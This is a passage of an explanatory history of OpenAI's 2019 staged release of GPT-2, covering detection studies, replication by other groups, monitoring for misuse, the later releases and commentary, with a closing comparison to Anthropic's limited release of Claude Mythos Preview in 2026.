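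The Middlebury group also ran a small test of GROVER, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that writes and detects fake news. GROVER's detector was far less accurate on the fine-tuned models' text than on ordinary GPT-2 output, and labelled only a small share of the fine-tuned text as machine-written. But it almost never labelled human writing as machine-written, and the group argued that a single network would be suspect if even one or two per cent of its posts were flagged.

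The argument depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human text. If it catches 2% of generated posts, it will flag 20 in a network of 1,000. If it wrongly flags one human post in a thousand, a network of real people with the same number of posts would produce about one flag, so 20 would stand out. If it wrongly flags 2% of human posts, real people would produce 20 as well, and the flags would be worthless. "Near-100%" accuracy on human text is compatible with either rate, and a small sample cannot distinguish them.

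### Oregon and Texas

Oregon does not appear to have published a paper on its bias probes. The plan, as Solaiman and colleagues described it, was to use a battery of prompts to map a model's tendencies on subjects from race and gender to conspiracy theories. The bias tests in their November report were OpenAI's own work, so the partnerships contributed less on bias than on the other two subjects in the May offer. OpenAI's staff collected at least 100 continuations of each prompt and sorted them by hand. They found, for instance, that the models usually made "the criminal" a man, and they saw no significant difference between 774M and 1.5B on gender, race or religion. OpenAI said in the report that these probes were not comprehensive and that the field needed to collaborate on better methods.

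The Texas work led to a paper, but only in 2022. In a response to a US government request for information, the university's Applied Research Laboratories (ARL:UT, 2022) described its team as one of OpenAI's four partners and cited its research on detecting generated technical text. The paper, *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* (Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues, 2022), considers an adversary who fine-tunes GPT-2 to write fake scientific abstracts. The defender cannot see the adversary's model, but can fine-tune another copy of GPT-2 on similar material, train a detector on that copy's output, and then improve the detector with a few of the adversary's texts that an expert has labelled.

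The detector needed the expert's labels to work well. When trained only on the defender's own biomedical imitations, it reached at best 67% accuracy on the adversary's mostly biomedical abstracts, where guessing would score 50%. Adding 100 labelled examples raised the same detector's accuracy to 81%. The best version, which the researchers had first trained on a broad range of scientific writing, reached 91% with 100 labels. When the defender's imitations were of physics abstracts instead, it needed 500 labels to do as well. An expert could label a few hundred abstracts in an afternoon or two, so these results are fairly encouraging for a journal editor who already has examples of the fakes, but less so for one who hasn't seen any before.

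With these results, the researchers answered the first of OpenAI's two announced questions for Texas, about detection after fine-tuning on specialised text. They left the second open because they deliberately gave the adversary and the defender the same kind of model, the 345M version, which anyone had been able to download since May 2019.

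## How did others respond, and how did the August and November releases follow?

People who downloaded the 345M model in May soon found it awkward to adapt. It took up only about 1.5 gigabytes on disk, but a Hacker News user explained that a standard graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory could not fine-tune it in the usual way, even on one example at a time. Training works backwards through the intermediate results of every layer to calculate how to change each parameter, and GPT-2's attention components produce many of these results. The programmer nshepperd reduced the memory needed with gradient checkpointing, which stores some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest when needed. This takes more computation but lets the training fit on the card.

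Max Woolf, who was writing a simpler fine-tuning tool, could not yet tell whether 345M wrote better than 117M. He expected to keep using 117M for generating text on demand, because 345M needed too much computing power. Another programmer put the new model into a chat bot the same day and found that replies took about three times as long.

The thread's participants disagreed about the danger. One dismissed 345M as "just a slightly larger demo model", and another thought it silly to believe that the governments behind troll armies could not recreate GPT-2 themselves. Those who saw a danger worried mostly about volume. A reader can often spot a doctored photograph at a glance, but may need several paragraphs, or a reviewer's whole history, to recognise generated text. One user gave OpenAI's approach some support, suggesting that publishing technology six months behind the state of the art might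 be a reasonable compromise.

Also in May, Adam King launched Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type an opening and read GPT-2's continuation without writing any code. Other uses followed over the summer. A former OpenAI intern developed Deep TabNine, which was trained on about two million GitHub files to complete programmers' code. Researchers at Grammarly used GPT-2 to correct grammar, and Hugging Face, a language software company, built a document editor that suggested the next words. Solaiman and colleagues cited such projects as evidence that larger models would be useful too, but they also expected easier-to-use tools to help less skilled attackers.

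### Could others already build such models?

OpenAI had justified the May release partly by claiming that many actors could already train a model as capable as 345M. Later events supported this. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as the 1.5B model. Groups that can do such work can also train a 345M model. Some of them probably finished after May, so the evidence fits "could soon" slightly better than "could already". The count of groups may be too low, because OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got.

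Most developers whose decisions became public withheld something. In May, Hugging Face released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2, with a discussion of the ethics, but kept its large model private. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345M version of its text generator, HAIM, and noted that this matched the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. Other developers were apparently using the size OpenAI chose in May as a reference point.

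The GROVER team, led by Rowan Zellers, also withheld its larger models from the public at first and gave some researchers early access. But the team argued that developers should release large generators, because a generator is the best defence against its own output. A detector based on their largest model recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse and that no such defence is impenetrable.

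OpenAI's later research undermined part of the GROVER argument by showing that a defender did not need the generator itself to detect its output. In November, OpenAI published a detector based on RoBERTa, a language model better suited to analysing text than to writing it. The detector identified the 1.5B model's output with about 95% accuracy, and RoBERTa detectors consistently outperformed GPT-2 detectors of equivalent capacity.

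A defender did need good examples of the model's writing, however. OpenAI found that detectors learned most from the output of larger models, and that they handled varied text best when trained on nucleus samples. In nucleus sampling, the program chooses each next piece of text from the most probable options, whose probabilities together reach a set total, such as 90%. OpenAI's May dataset included text from the 1.5B model, but only from plain and top-k sampling, and outsiders without the weights could not generate the more useful nucleus samples themselves. This gives some support to Vanya Cohen, who told MIT Technology Review in August that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

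Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, both from Brown University, had replicated GPT-2 and published their model that month, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI had written in its August announcement that nobody had yet released a 1.5B model. Withholding the weights had therefore delayed a comparable public model by about six months.

Others could have ended that delay sooner. In April 2026, surprisetalk (2026) posted an old article to Hacker News under the headline *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. Yaroslav Bulatov replied that he and Ben Mann had trained a language model at around the same time and had wanted to publish it as "a kind of GPT-2.5", but friends at OpenAI pushed them to keep the weights closed. Bulatov held no grudge, and he thought that GPT-2 had not been a great model and that releasing his own would mainly have brought publicity.

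Another user in the thread quoted Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had announced in June 2019 that he would publish his replication. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked to him for an hour the next day. He came away with a better opinion of the company's internal debate but still intended to publish. After further thought he decided against it, because he did not want to set an example of one person overriding other researchers' reasonable safety concerns. He hoped to influence someone who might one day hold a much more dangerous model. His reason was close to OpenAI's wish to practise for later systems.

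Informal persuasion of this kind worked on several developers, but it fails if even one publishes. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, suspected that fewer people would have built copies if OpenAI had released GPT-2, because some wanted to prove the company wrong. He mentioned GROVER, the Brown model and CTRL, a text generator from Salesforce. The explanation fits the Brown students, who called their post *We replicated GPT-2 because you can too*. It fits GROVER less well, since that team was studying how to detect fake news and also withheld its largest models.

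### Watching for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into three tiers: people with little skill or money, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored teams. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence.

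OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but they showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussions had declined by the May release. It attributed the discussions to the press coverage in February. It saw a few explicit public plans for misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. By November, it still had no evidence that anyone who talked about using GPT-2 for spam or phishing had begun to write the software.

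This is fairly good evidence about amateurs, who often plan in public. It is weak evidence about governments or organised criminals, as OpenAI acknowledged, and the company knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI was also looking for conversations and code rather than generated text in circulation, so a spammer who worked alone and told no one could have posted thousands of comments without being noticed.

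It is also unclear how much can be inferred about the larger models from the quiet months. Perhaps few people wanted to abuse a text generator, in which case 774M and 1.5B would be fairly safe too. Or perhaps people tried the small models and found them too unreliable, in which case a better model could lead to misuse. OpenAI wrote in November that misuse would become more likely as the output became more reliable and coherent.

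### 774M in August, 1.5B in November

OpenAI released the 774M model in August, along with the first version of its report. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that readers found generated news nearly as credible as real news and that detectors were not accurate enough to rely on. It also found that coordination among developers was "difficult, but possible". OpenAI made its positive case for the release in the report, citing minimal evidence of misuse, a range of beneficial applications, and what it had learned from partners and other researchers.

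OpenAI said it planned to release the 1.5B model within a few months, although a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change that plan. This was the closest it came to stating a condition for release. In May it had promised to share its rules of thumb for such decisions. Solaiman and colleagues instead reported that they had found it hard to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and called for principled frameworks that did not yet exist.

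The 1.5B model followed in November. OpenAI said the small increase in credibility over 774M, from 6.72 to 6.91 on Cornell's scale, made it more inclined to release the model. It acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, but said it was going ahead with its staged plan to give other developers a complete test case.

The evidence can be set against the factors that OpenAI had listed in May:

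| Factor named in May | By August, for 774M | By November, for 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of generating coherent text | Hand-picked articles almost as credible as real news | Unselected stories only slightly more credible than 774M's |
| Role of humans | A person chose the articles in the reader study | Convincing spam without much human oversight still difficult |
| Replication by others | More than five groups, but no public 1.5B model | The Brown model and larger models public |
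| Evidence of use | Talk of misuse, no clear cases | No strong evidence of misuse |
| Proofs of concept | Fake reviews | Propaganda in four extremist styles |
| Demand for beneficial uses | Code completion, grammar correction, writing aids | Further creative and commercial uses |
| Views of others | Partners, researchers and policymakers | The same groups |

The biggest change between August and November was in others' ability to replicate the 1.5B model, which strengthened the case for releasing it. Once people could download a similar model elsewhere, withholding OpenAI's version protected very little. The Middlebury researchers' proofs of concept were a reason to withhold it, because they showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. But extremists could already do that with the public models.

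One weakness of the credibility argument is that OpenAI compared 1.5B only with 774M, the previous release. The increase was 0.19 points over 774M, but 0.84 points over 345M, the largest public model until August. A developer that compares each model only with the last one can approve a series of small increases without ever deciding whether the total is acceptable. The biggest increase here was from 345M to 774M, and OpenAI released 774M when Cornell had tested only hand-picked articles.

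Several Hacker News users tried the 1.5B model in November. One got a biography of a climber who had scaled five 8,000-metre peaks in the Swiss Alps within 24 hours, and asked whether anyone who knew nothing about climbing would notice that it was false. Others thought the errors were obvious, since the text also placed one mountain in both China and Europe. Another user argued that 1.5B was still too weak for fake news, but that the smaller models had long been good enough to flood a forum with comments of one to three sentences. If so, the models OpenAI had held back mattered least for astroturfing, and its important decisions were the ones it made in February and May.

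OpenAI thought the experiment had gone well, and in August it called staged release and partnerships together "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Outside experts who spoke to MIT Technology Review that month were less enthusiastic. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, did not think staging had been very useful for a model that others could replicate so easily, though it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt at a gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment because it had made researchers debate the subject.

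Huyen's objection is strong for the last three months, when the Brown model was already public. It is weaker for the first six, which OpenAI and its partners used to research detection and misuse.

### Later judgements

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report, later classified release methods more systematically in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Her six levels run from fully closed, through staged release, hosted website access, programming interface access and downloadable models, to fully open. OpenAI had by then moved along this scale, offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through a programming interface while keeping the weights on its own computers.

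Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, was more critical in his 2024 essay. He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted happened, but mostly years later, with much better systems, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use was mass-producing low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. He thought the company had wrongly imagined abusers as skilled as itself, when abuse spread only after simple interfaces such as ChatGPT appeared. He also regretted that, apart from the study of synthetic news, it had run so few experiments to support its list of dangers.

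Clark's other argument was about cost. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at a cautious $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper so quickly. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave an even lower figure of about $20 for a model of the same class. Clark's numbers imply a 200-fold fall in five years:

log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 halvings in 60 months, or one about every 8 months

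At that rate, the cost would have fallen by a little more than half during the nine months of the staged release. A decline that fast is a good argument against trying to keep a model like GPT-2 scarce for years, but OpenAI was only trying to delay its release long enough to study the risks.

The March 2025 dispute over OpenAI's "outsized caution" was also about the reason for that caution. OpenAI linked its GPT-2 decision to an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person across most mental work, would arrive in a sudden jump, and that developers could therefore only practise for it on weaker systems. According to Nolan, Miles Brundage replied that none of the caution had rested on a belief in a sudden jump, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. He feared that the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone with a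 concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to delay a release.

Evidence from 2019 gives each side some support. Clark told MIT Technology Review that August that developers would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research if they were to build AGI, and that OpenAI was creating one. So the company was practising for AGI. But Clark did not mention a sudden jump, and practising makes just as much sense if progress is gradual. OpenAI's reasons in May, such as the relative risk of each model and the chance of replication, did not depend on either view.

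The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also defended the 2019 decision, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He pointed out that critics had demanded the immediate release of the full model when nobody knew what its effects would be. The effects turned out to be negligible, but he thought the caution seemed silly only in hindsight. He added that iterative deployment lets a developer test a system while it can still switch it off, as he said had happened with GPT-2. This is only partly true, because OpenAI could have stopped before releasing the next size but could not withdraw the models it had already published.

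Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos revived the comparison in 2026. In the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks, Anthropic said it was offering Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because of a large increase in capabilities. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* found the evidence much stronger than in 2019. GPT-2 wrote passable text at best, whereas Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test using Firefox browser flaws, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous model.

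The Decoder also argued that gradual release had not caught on in the years between. Most developers had instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. In the Hacker News thread that April, one user said the two cases were not equivalent because OpenAI had been deciding whether to publish GPT-2's weights.

According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic made Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available two months later, on 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos 5 only to the vetted partners who already had the preview.
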